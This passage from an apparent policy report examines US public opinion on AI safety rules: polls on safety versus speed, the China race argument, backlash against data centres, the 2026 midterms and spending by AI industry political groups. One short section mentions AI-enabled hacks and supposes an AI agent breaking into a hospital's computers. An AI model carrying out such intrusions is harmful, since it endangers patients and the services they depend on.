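On the five tests, a retirement loss after a long pause might score about 3.5, the same as unleaded petrol. People would feel it at once and couldn't easily avoid it, but they could only partly trace its cause and might disagree about whether it was unfair. A loss after a sudden pause with no accident to justify it could score 4.5, because savers would know whom to blame and see no good reason for the loss.

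Delaying a rule would do little to hide its cost from investors. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would apply 18 months after the vote, and chatbot users might have forgotten the vote by then. But if investors expected the act's limits to hurt chipmakers, they would sell their shares on the day it passed, and savers could read about the vote and their losses in the same news report.

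## Does public support survive slower progress and the fear of losing to China?

Most polls ask about AI safety rules without mentioning a cost, so they are a poor guide to whether voters would think a new AI law was worth a smaller retirement account. For example, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of likely voters in June 2026 agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Verasight asked about several safety rules that month, also without mentioning a cost.

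Few people would oppose AI safety rules if they had to give up nothing in return. Surveys are more informative when they make people choose between rules and something else they may want, such as faster progress or a lead over China.

### Rules or speed

The best-known result of this kind comes from a Gallup poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a group that studies how the United States can stay competitive in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Republicans chose the rules almost as often as Democrats, 79 per cent compared with 88 per cent.

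The result is getting old, as the interviews took place from 25 April to 5 May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026). Gallup and SCSP surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026, but the summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) covers trust, training and economic expectations, and gives no new figure for this trade-off.

Other pollsters have since asked similar questions. Fox News commissioned two polls (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*; Fox News, 2026) from a Democratic and a Republican firm working together. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a poll by Change Research.

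| Source | When and whom | Alternative to rules or caution | For rules or caution | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Spring 2025, adults | Developing AI as quickly as possible | 80% | 9% |
| Balara | December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Swartz | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Avoiding the risk that China takes the lead | A majority | A minority |
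| Fox News | May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Promoting innovation | 80% | 19% |

These margins are large, but they don't show that four in five Americans would make a real sacrifice. Slower development is a sacrifice only for people who want AI to develop faster. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 56 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI and 18 per cent were more excited than concerned, so many of the people who told Gallup they would accept slower progress would probably welcome it.

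The wording may also have increased support for the rules. Gallup asked about "maintaining" them, which makes them sound like the status quo and faster development sound like a risky change. In May, Fox asked voters about "protecting public interests" versus "promoting innovation" but didn't say that choosing one would reduce the other, so voters could reasonably assume that companies would keep innovating either way.

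In an AI Policy Institute poll, 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8. They also preferred standards to a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66 per cent to 21. When the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, however, 63 per cent chose the ban. Majority support for a ban therefore appears to depend on there being no milder option, so opponents could defeat it by proposing safety standards instead.

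### Safety against innovation in seven countries

People may choose differently when a policy has several features. Political scientists test this with conjoint experiments. They show people pairs of invented policies with randomly varied features and ask which policy they prefer, which lets the researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports such an experiment, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals about AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

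People chose the proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often, or roughly 56 per cent of the time against 44. The aim had about four times the effect of either of the other features. In about 43 per cent of the pairs, however, both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, people chose safety over innovation about 60 per cent of the time.

That is a clear win, but much narrower than 80 to 9. Part of the gap comes from the method. Respondents couldn't answer "not sure", and the main analysis includes those who failed an attention check, whose careless answers pull the result towards 50–50. Respondents had also just read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, which may have made "innovation" more concrete to them. If so, polls that mention innovation without explaining what it could bring will tend to exaggerate support for safety rules.

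The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and too weak in China to distinguish from no preference. It was also weaker among well-educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. Politicians probably hear most from these people, so they may underestimate how much other voters care about safety.

### When AI also creates jobs

A benefit that people can easily picture seems to weaken their support for strict rules. Social Europe (2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, including the United States, Britain, France and South Korea. The researchers described three situations and asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers. Support for strict rules was highest when firms cut jobs without extra profit, lower when their profits rose, and lowest when AI created new jobs as well as destroying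 old ones.

People can want a regulator and still want it to regulate AI lightly if the technology creates jobs. In the new-jobs scenario, the average person wanted less than moderate regulation at almost every point on the political spectrum, with the left a narrow exception. Yet a majority in each of these countries wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in Britain.

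The 2024 and 2025 survey was about AI in the workplace, so it is only indirect evidence of how people would react to a cap on training. Its respondents also had no reason to doubt that the new jobs would appear, whereas in a real campaign the other side would dispute any promise of jobs. Still, opponents of a rule would probably persuade more people by talking about 800 jobs at a local data centre than by talking about innovation.

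### Do heavy users want weaker rules?

Higher prices, refusals and withdrawn models would most affect people who use AI every day. If they already opposed regulation, that would be an early warning of a consumer backlash. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults between 16 June and 19 July, breaks down opinion by how often people had used AI in the past month. Heavy users are those who had used it "many times" or almost every day.

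| The government has regulated AI | Heavy users | Light users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 63% | 70% | 71% |
| About the right amount | 29% | 21% | 15% |
| Too much | 6% | 8% | 13% |

Heavy users are somewhat more content with current policy, but they say "too little" about ten times as often as "too much", and they are the least likely of the three groups to say "too much". The eight-point gap in the first row could be due to chance, because the survey included only 253 non-users.

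The centre had asked the same question in February and March, mostly of the same people, and the government forced Fable 5 offline between the two surveys. The share who thought there was too much regulation was 8.2 per cent before the suspension and 8.3 per cent after. Among heavy users it rose from 5 per cent to 6. A wave of anger about the suspension would have shown up in these figures. This is a weak test, though, because most Americans knew little about the dispute and few had used Fable 5.

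Heavy users do have more to lose. Among them, 29 per cent expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years and 29 per cent expected it to be bad, compared with 9 and 54 per cent of non-users. The question about regulation didn't mention a higher price or a missing feature, so the answers show only that heavy users don't object to regulation in principle. They could still object to a particular rule that made their chatbot worse.

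### The China argument

Opponents of strict rules often warn about China. Swartz notes that President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, have argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. The administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

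The argument against slowing down is roughly that the most capable AI may determine which country has better weapons, better cyber-defences and a stronger economy. American law can't bind a laboratory in Beijing. On this view, if American developers slow down and Chinese developers don't, somebody will build the dangerous model anyway, perhaps a little later, and it will belong to a government that Americans can't vote out. The United States would then have given up its lead without becoming any safer.

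This objection is serious for some rules and weak for others. Writing a safety report takes staff time but wouldn't noticeably slow a training run. A 60-day government review would delay a release, but the developer could keep working on its next model. But if American developers were six months ahead and paused training for a year without an agreement with China, they could end up six months behind.

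Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that Washington's idea of a race with China may misrepresent what China is trying to do with AI. It quotes Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, on an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". She was describing policymakers, but voters seem harder to persuade.

### How much do voters care about leading?

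Most Americans like the idea of leading China in AI, but how strongly they appear to feel depends on the question. In Gallup's poll for SCSP, 79 per cent called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In RAND's survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025, 37 per cent rated the importance of American leadership 10 out of 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 43 per cent thought leadership extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too or not at all important.

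In the same Pew Research Center survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, and only 12 per cent thought the United States was ahead. A warning that the United States could fall behind might make people in the first group want to catch up, or it might seem out of date to them.

Nor do Americans expect much help from AI in competing with China. Only 5 per cent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in the spring that AI would have a positive effect on that competition over ten years, while 43 per cent expected a negative one. (Some may have meant that AI would make the rivalry more dangerous, and others that China would win it.)

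Like safety rules, the race argument gets more support when people don't hear its drawbacks. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters an unattributed statement by David Sacks urging the country to "do everything we can to help our companies win" and to remove red tape. Thirty-five per cent agreed, 21 per cent disagreed, and the rest did neither. The statement didn't mention that removing red tape might mean removing safety rules. When Change Research asked voters to choose between beating China and safety, most chose stricter rules, even though a majority in its earlier poll had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

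In March, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a poll that is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. The poll compared how many people supported each goal, which doesn't show which goal they would give up. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear losing work to AI, paid for it.

Young people seem especially unconcerned about competition with China. Only 26 per cent of adults under 30 told the Pew Research Center that American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 56 per cent of those 65 and over. This may explain why the age gap reversed between the two Fox polls. In December, when the alternative to caution was staying ahead of countries like China, voters under 30 were more cautious than older ones. In May, when the alternative was innovation, they were less cautious, with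 66 per cent putting protecting the public first, compared with 88 per cent of voters 65 and over.

Young adults aren't enthusiastic about AI either. Gallup (2026) found that 47 per cent of them thought it did more harm than good, up from 36 per cent in 2025. But if a rule took away an AI product they used, a campaign about that product would probably persuade them more easily than one about losing to China.

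### Do warnings about China change minds?

The clearest sign that fear of losing to China can weaken public support for limits on AI comes from a survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, conducted in 2024 or earlier. It asked people whether they preferred policies that limited rapid AI development or policies that allowed it, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for limits fell from 66 per cent to 50, and support for allowing rapid development rose from 19 per cent to 33.

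A 16-point drop is large for a single prompt. Some of it may not reflect a real change of mind, because people who are asked the same question before and after a warning can guess what the pollster expects. They also heard no reply to the warning. Limits still won by 17 points, in a survey whose published summary presents the China threat as a way to weaken support for limits.

A better test would show the warning to a randomly chosen group and compare their answers with everyone else's. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an experiment published in 2019, did this with a short news article arguing that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The article had little effect on people's views about military AI or cooperation with China. An article on the danger of an arms race reduced support for more military investment by 27 per cent.

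This experiment has two problems as a guide to current politics. It took place years before ChatGPT, and its questions were about military spending, not safety rules. Also, all participants, including the comparison group, first read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. The article could only add to a warning they had already seen, so its small effect is unsurprising.

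Politicians can answer the China argument much more comfortably if they support safeguards than if they support a halt. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the claim that data centres help the country compete with nations like China. The reply that companies should build them in a way that protects consumers and the environment, and should pay their fair share, had a net rating of +44. The reply that the country should slow or stop construction had a net rating of only +4. The second reply also attacked tech billionaires, so the policy difference may not explain the whole gap, but the result fits what the AI Policy Institute found about bans and standards.

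Others try to answer it with a treaty. In focus groups in July and August 2026, some conservative men worried that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States did. Engagious, which was testing messages in favour of safety rules, reports in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) that most of these men supported a binding international agreement. An agreement might not reassure the wider public, though. America's New Majority Project found that 74 per cent didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with one, and voters in Fox News's May poll split almost evenly on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries.

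### Why fear of China helps some rules

People who fear China want the United States to stay ahead of it. In theory, export controls widen the American lead by slowing China, while a domestic training cap narrows it by slowing American developers. A voter can therefore support export controls and oppose a training cap without contradiction.

AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,023 likely voters in which 67 per cent gave priority to "keeping powerful AI technology away from America's enemies" and 21 per cent to helping American companies develop AI faster. The result does not show that voters prefer safety to speed, because the first option concerns enemies' access to AI, and someone who wanted no rules on American developers could still choose it.

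The poll does show that voters, by 64 per cent to 25, would rather restrict sales of advanced chips and technology when national security requires it than help American companies sell more. Such restrictions can also cost chipmakers and their shareholders money through lost sales, but the question didn't mention the effect on retirement accounts.

Republicans support these controls the most. The MATCH Act would stop companies in allied countries from selling China the chipmaking equipment that American companies can't sell it. It had the support of 77 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats. In an earlier poll reported by TIME, 73 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China.

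Fear of foreign rivals can also build support for a domestic rule if the rule looks like a security measure. *The AI Safety Majority* found that national-security testing of the most capable models was more popular among Republicans (65 per cent) than among Democrats (56 per cent). This could help the American AI Security Act, which assigns testing to the NSA. The order against Fable 5 went further, as an export control that ended up taking a model away from Americans.

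A long pause would be much harder to present this way. Its supporters could argue that strict export controls would slow China enough to make a pause safe, but voters would have to believe both that the controls worked and that Chinese developers couldn't get around them.

### People answer polls for free

Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the closest any pollster has come to testing whether support survives the opposing case. In the summer of 2025, 1,202 adults read briefings and the strongest arguments from both sides, which experts from each side had checked. Between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation. Yet 79 per cent still supported a government test for AI programs that make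 important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring and healthcare, before anyone could use them. This is good evidence that support doesn't depend on ignorance of the objections. But nobody in these surveys had to give anything up, and people who accept that a rule may hurt innovation might still object to losing a tool they use at work.

Many of the sponsors also hoped for a particular result. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accuses the firm Blue Rose Research of presenting a Democratic messaging exercise as a neutral survey about AI, citing a final slide about which rhetoric increases support for Democrats. ITIF is itself a technology think tank with opinions about AI policy, and it sponsored the February poll on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The *AI Safety Majority* report announces its conclusion in its title. Reassuringly, sponsors with very different aims have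 all found more support for rules than for speed, though the size of the majority is much less certain.

None of these trade-offs involved people's own chatbots costing $5 more a month, refusing more of their requests or becoming unavailable until spring. The British poll on banning under-16s from social media suggests that such changes might reduce support, since the prospect of identity checks reduced support by about as much as the China warning did.

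After a loss of 16 points, a safety rule that started with 80 per cent support would keep a comfortable majority, but a pause that started with 55 per cent would fall to 39. A pause that both took away a product and seemed to help China might lose support for each reason, although the losses would partly overlap because some people would drop their support for either one.

Support for a rule doesn't always fall further when people experience its drawbacks than when they only imagine them. When Britain's age checks began, for example, support for them fell by less than 16 points and then partly recovered. Pollsters could learn more about support for AI rules quite cheaply by telling a random half of respondents that a rule would add $5 to a monthly subscription, and telling the other half nothing about the price.

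## Whom do voters blame for the everyday costs of AI?

Many Americans believe that AI is already raising their electricity bills and threatening their jobs, and they mostly blame the companies that build it. Nobody has yet had to pay $5 more a month for a chatbot because of a safety law. Anger at these companies could protect frontier AI rules from a backlash, but it could also lead to much tougher restrictions that users later regret.

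### Electricity bills and data centres

The share of voters who held AI data centres at least somewhat responsible for rising household electricity costs grew from 54 per cent in October 2025 to 58 per cent in November. The figures come from Morning Consult polls collected in *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026).

A data centre's actual effect on electricity prices varies by place, and it can make electricity cheaper for its neighbours. Suppose a local grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and its customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so these costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre that used another billion kilowatt-hours and needed no new equipment would reduce that to about 9.1 cents. If the grid had to spend an extra $200 million a year on power stations and lines to serve it, the cost would rise to about 10.9 cents. A household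 that used 900 kilowatt-hours a month would save about $8 a month in the first case and pay about $8 more in the second.

Economists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that electricity prices generally rose less from 2019 to 2024 in the American states where demand grew fastest. But in PJM, a grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, the independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of costs to data centres for the year that began in June 2025. That is nearly $140 for each resident, although businesses pay part of it.

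People can also be wrong about who is paying. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres fund schools and hold down property taxes, but a Washington Post poll in Alberto's collection found that 51 per cent of voters believe the centres make tax bills worse.

People who oppose data centres cite the environment more often than their bills. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent of whom opposed construction in their community. When the researchers asked why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life, 13 per cent distrust of AI or the industry, and 10 per cent utility costs.

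Opposition to local data centres has grown fast. Alberto cites Change Research polls in which opposition rose from 26 per cent of voters in March 2025 to 65 per cent by April 2026, while support fell from 51 per cent to about a quarter.

### Devices, jobs and hacked services

Data centres have also made memory chips more expensive. Manufacturers can earn more from memory for AI servers than from memory for laptops, and in December 2025 Micron, one of the three largest, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. Laptop buyers see only the total price and may not know that AI contributed to it. Memory prices aren't among the main reasons people give for opposing data centres, but people asked about local construction wouldn't naturally think of them.

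Many more voters fear that AI will eliminate jobs than have lost one to it. In a November 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, 58 per cent of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years, and 10 per cent expected the reverse. Yet only 12 per cent of employed voters were extremely concerned about their own job, while 29 per cent weren't concerned at all.

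Job losses from AI are hard to measure. Economists have found signs that employers are hiring fewer young people in occupations such as programming, but they disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused. Some employers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Workers can demand protection before economists settle this dispute. About eight in ten adults told pollsters that protecting the country's workers from AI should be a high priority for the government, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

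NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) lists a series of AI-enabled hacks among the reasons that public concern grew during the year. It is less clear whom the victims blame. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and the hospital had to cancel appointments, patients might blame the hospital, the agent's operator or the company that trained the model.

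Some politicians already hold the operators and developers of AI agents responsible. Crowell & Moring describe two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would make both liable for hacking incidents. A developer would struggle to persuade the victims of such an attack that safety rules were the real burden.

### How much did AI matter to voters?

The most quoted figure from the 2026 midterms is that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* splits this into 23 per cent who said "crucial" and 33 per cent who said "major". The polling company SSRS surveyed about 80,000 voters for the Associated Press and several television networks, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

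News organisations label the poll question differently. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) lists it as "AI & data centers", so somebody who feared human extinction and somebody who disliked a noisy building could both have answered "crucial". But the Associated Press and CBS News, which both commissioned the poll, wrote about "AI data centers", CBS News in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). If voters heard those words, they may have thought only about the buildings. With either wording, the result doesn't measure how many people voted with model safety in mind.

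AI also came last of the five issues Townhall listed. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90 per cent of voters, the cost of living for 89, the war in Iran for 74 and immigration enforcement for 73.

Other polls suggest that AI matters much less to voters. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. More than a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put it among their top two issues. The table also includes Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) and Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, which reports an AP-NORC poll.

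| What voters said | When | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is one of my two top issues | May and June 2026 | 6% | The Argument |
| AI is very important to my vote | Published October 2026 | 44%, 11th of 16 issues | Pew Research Center |
| New AI laws should be a high priority for Congress | Before the election | About 40% | Boston 25 News |
| AI and data centres were a crucial factor | November 2026 | 23% | Nazzaro and Frazin |
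| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | November 2026 | 56% | Townhall |

Most of these differences probably come from the format of the questions. A voter can call five issues major factors but can name only two as the most important. The 6 per cent and 56 per cent figures are therefore compatible, since a voter who cared mainly about petrol prices could still have counted data centres as a major factor.

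AI may also have become more important to voters over the summer, which included the Hugging Face break-in, several pauses in training and many campaign advertisements. Measuring any change would require asking The Argument's question again in November.

A backlash against light AI rules is less likely because people who rank AI well below the cost of living are unlikely to vote against a legislator over an audit requirement. For the same reason, legislators can't expect much reward for passing one.

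### Forty-one votes on data centres

Voters were much clearer when they could decide about data centres directly. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. Other counts differ slightly, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives 44 successful measures.

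Not all of these measures are bans, although some headlines described them that way. Many apply only to large projects, typically those that need more than 25 megawatts of power, and some last only 180 days. But Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports outright bans in 11 Ohio municipalities. In two of them, Urbana and Hubbard, more than three-quarters of voters supported the bans, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

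These places weren't typical of the country. Citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so the measures tended to appear where people already felt strongly. National polls also show majority opposition, but not by margins of 40 to 1.

Capital B also cites an advocacy group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was 10 to 1, the companies got very little for their money.

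Voter opposition to local data centres is the closest the United States has come to a mass revolt over AI, and these voters were demanding restrictions rather than resisting them. It was also an easy vote, because someone who votes against a local data centre still has the same chatbot at the same price the next morning. Any effect on the supply of computing power comes years later and is spread across the whole world.

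### Ohio, Texas and a Democratic wave

The Ohio Senate race was the clearest test of data centres as an issue in a national contest. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, spent millions of dollars on advertisements that called the Republican senator, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). The Republicans' Senate campaign committee described data centres in a memo as an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Brown won 50 per cent to 45.1 per cent in a state that President Trump had carried three times.

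Governor Greg Abbott had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he said the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called the change "in name only" and promised a moratorium.

But Democrats won across the country. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and early exit polls put the president's approval at 38 per cent, according to CBS News (2026). So Brown and Hinojosa might have won without mentioning data centres. The Conversation's researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. This is suggestive, but people may have decided to vote for Brown first and adopted his view of data centres afterwards.

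Two other results make it doubtful that AI changed many votes. Voters split on which party would handle AI better, although Democrats had an advantage on several other issues. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but voted Republican anyway.

Supporters of rules on the models themselves also did well. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's, both won seats in the House. Abdul El-Sayed, who wants to ban superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable successors, won a Senate seat in Michigan. Supporting such rules clearly didn't stop these candidates from winning, though their victories don't prove that voters wanted the rules.

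### What the political groups advertised

AI companies and their investors had a strong incentive to look for the argument against regulation that would win the most votes. If they had thought people were worried about more expensive or less useful chatbots, they could have campaigned on that.

Leading the Future, the best-funded of the AI industry's political groups, wants a light federal framework instead of separate state laws. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. But its first Texas advertisement didn't mention AI directly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). It praised the candidate as a "Trump conservative" and talked about investing in American technology to beat China.

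When it announced these advertisements, Leading the Future (2025) promised jobs, economic growth, national security and protection for users and families, but did not mention subscription prices or lost features. Later advertisements against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, reportedly attacked his past work at Palantir, a software company with immigration enforcement contracts.

This is moderately good evidence that campaign professionals didn't expect consumer costs to win votes. But these are only some of the group's messages, and no frontier AI law had yet raised a price or removed a feature. The group might use the argument if a future law did either.

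Politicians who attacked data centres talked about costs that people could feel. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that, two months before the election, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on advertisements that mentioned data centres.

NDTV Profit gives the following totals for the two main AI groups, from a time when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided:

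| Group | What it wants | Spending | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Stricter rules | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Public First also depends on industry money. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million its political committee raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The contest was therefore partly between rival developers and their investors, who have the kind of concentrated interests that Wilson expected to organise.

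Leading the Future's better success rate is misleading because it gave most of its money to candidates who were already likely to win. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both groups largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections, so the November results are a poor measure of which side's argument was more popular.

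The group's most prominent success was Bores's defeat in a Democratic primary in June. The group spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million to support him. His defeat is the best available counterexample to the idea that sponsors of AI rules are safe. But it was a single primary in Manhattan, and if the main attack was about Palantir, the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act.

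Winning that race also drew objections from many OpenAI employees, and Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

The group can still achieve a lot without public support. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats. A few allies in the Senate could be enough to stop a bill that most voters like.

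### Opposing a data centre is not supporting a safety test

The ballot results concern quite different issues from those that frontier AI rules address, so they are weak evidence of support for such rules. A resident worried about water will be satisfied if the developer builds elsewhere, even though the move doesn't change how safe the models trained there are. Likewise, SB 53 could work perfectly without lowering anyone's electricity bill or reducing the noise from cooling fans.

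People's stated reasons support this distinction. Only 13 per cent of respondents in The Conversation's survey expressed distrust of AI or its industry when they explained their views on data centres. A September poll by the New York Times and Siena University, covered in TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026), found that 18 per cent cited general distrust or dislike of AI, while 32 per cent cited water or the environment.

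People can also support data centres and want AI to be regulated. Building unions still support data centres, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). An electrician could reasonably want the work and also want the government to test the AI systems that run there.

The parties also differ more over data centres than over human control of AI. Pew Research Center found that 75 per cent of voters who preferred Democratic candidates disliked leaders who supported local data centres, compared with 44 per cent of those who preferred Republicans. Most people in both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was highly important. A safety bill might therefore lose some Republican support if its sponsors presented it as part of a campaign against data centres.

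The two attitudes overlap. In the CBS News exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good also opposed data centres in their community. For some of them, the local data centre may be the only part of AI they could vote against. But evidence that the public supports safety rules has to come from polls about those rules, not from an Ohio referendum on electricity use.

If Congress responded to anger about data centres by requiring annual audits of AI models, electricity bills would stay the same, and voters would have reason to think that nothing had been done for them.

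### Does anger at AI protect the rules?

If a developer raised its prices and blamed a safety law, it would start at a disadvantage in persuading customers. In polls for an advocacy group critical of technology companies, the net favourability of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was −16 in June 2025 and −36 in a later round. Politicians would also hesitate to take the company's side. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's spending. He has an interest in saying so, but the memo about Husted suggests that some Republicans agreed.

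This protection has limits, because people can dislike a company and still want its product. Gallup's April 2026 survey of 14- to 29-year-olds, also in Alberto's collection, found that they used AI as much as before, although their excitement about it had fallen 14 points in a year and their anger had risen nine. The people who protested about GPT-4o were furious with OpenAI because they wanted to keep using its model. If the government took away a popular chatbot, users might be angry with both the government and the company.

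Anger could also produce restrictions, such as limits on data centres, that cost users far more than any safety report. National Law Review predicts that existing facilities would face less competition and might charge higher rents. If the limits made running a model 20 per cent more expensive, and inference accounted for half the price of a $20 subscription, passing on the full increase would add $2 a month. That is 80 times the 2.5 cents listed in the earlier table for a large developer's reports and audits.

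Some bills would deliberately move costs to AI users. The No Harm Data Centers Act would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. In the local grid example, a household would no longer pay the extra $8 on its electricity bill, but AI companies would have another expense to recover from their customers. Many voters would consider that fair, and those who never use AI would be better off.

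Demands may go further. In the New York Times and Siena poll, 38 per cent of voters supported a total ban on building more data centres. El-Sayed's proposals show how a politician can combine popular anger about AI with strict development limits.

The protective effect seems more convincing for reporting and audit rules, which take nothing away from users and give an unpopular industry little to complain about. The danger of overreach is greater for development limits and local bans. Even with these measures, people may not connect the cost with the decision that caused it. A subscriber in Oregon who found in 2028 that she could ask her chatbot fewer questions would be unlikely to trace the change to an Ohio town's vote on electricity use two years earlier.
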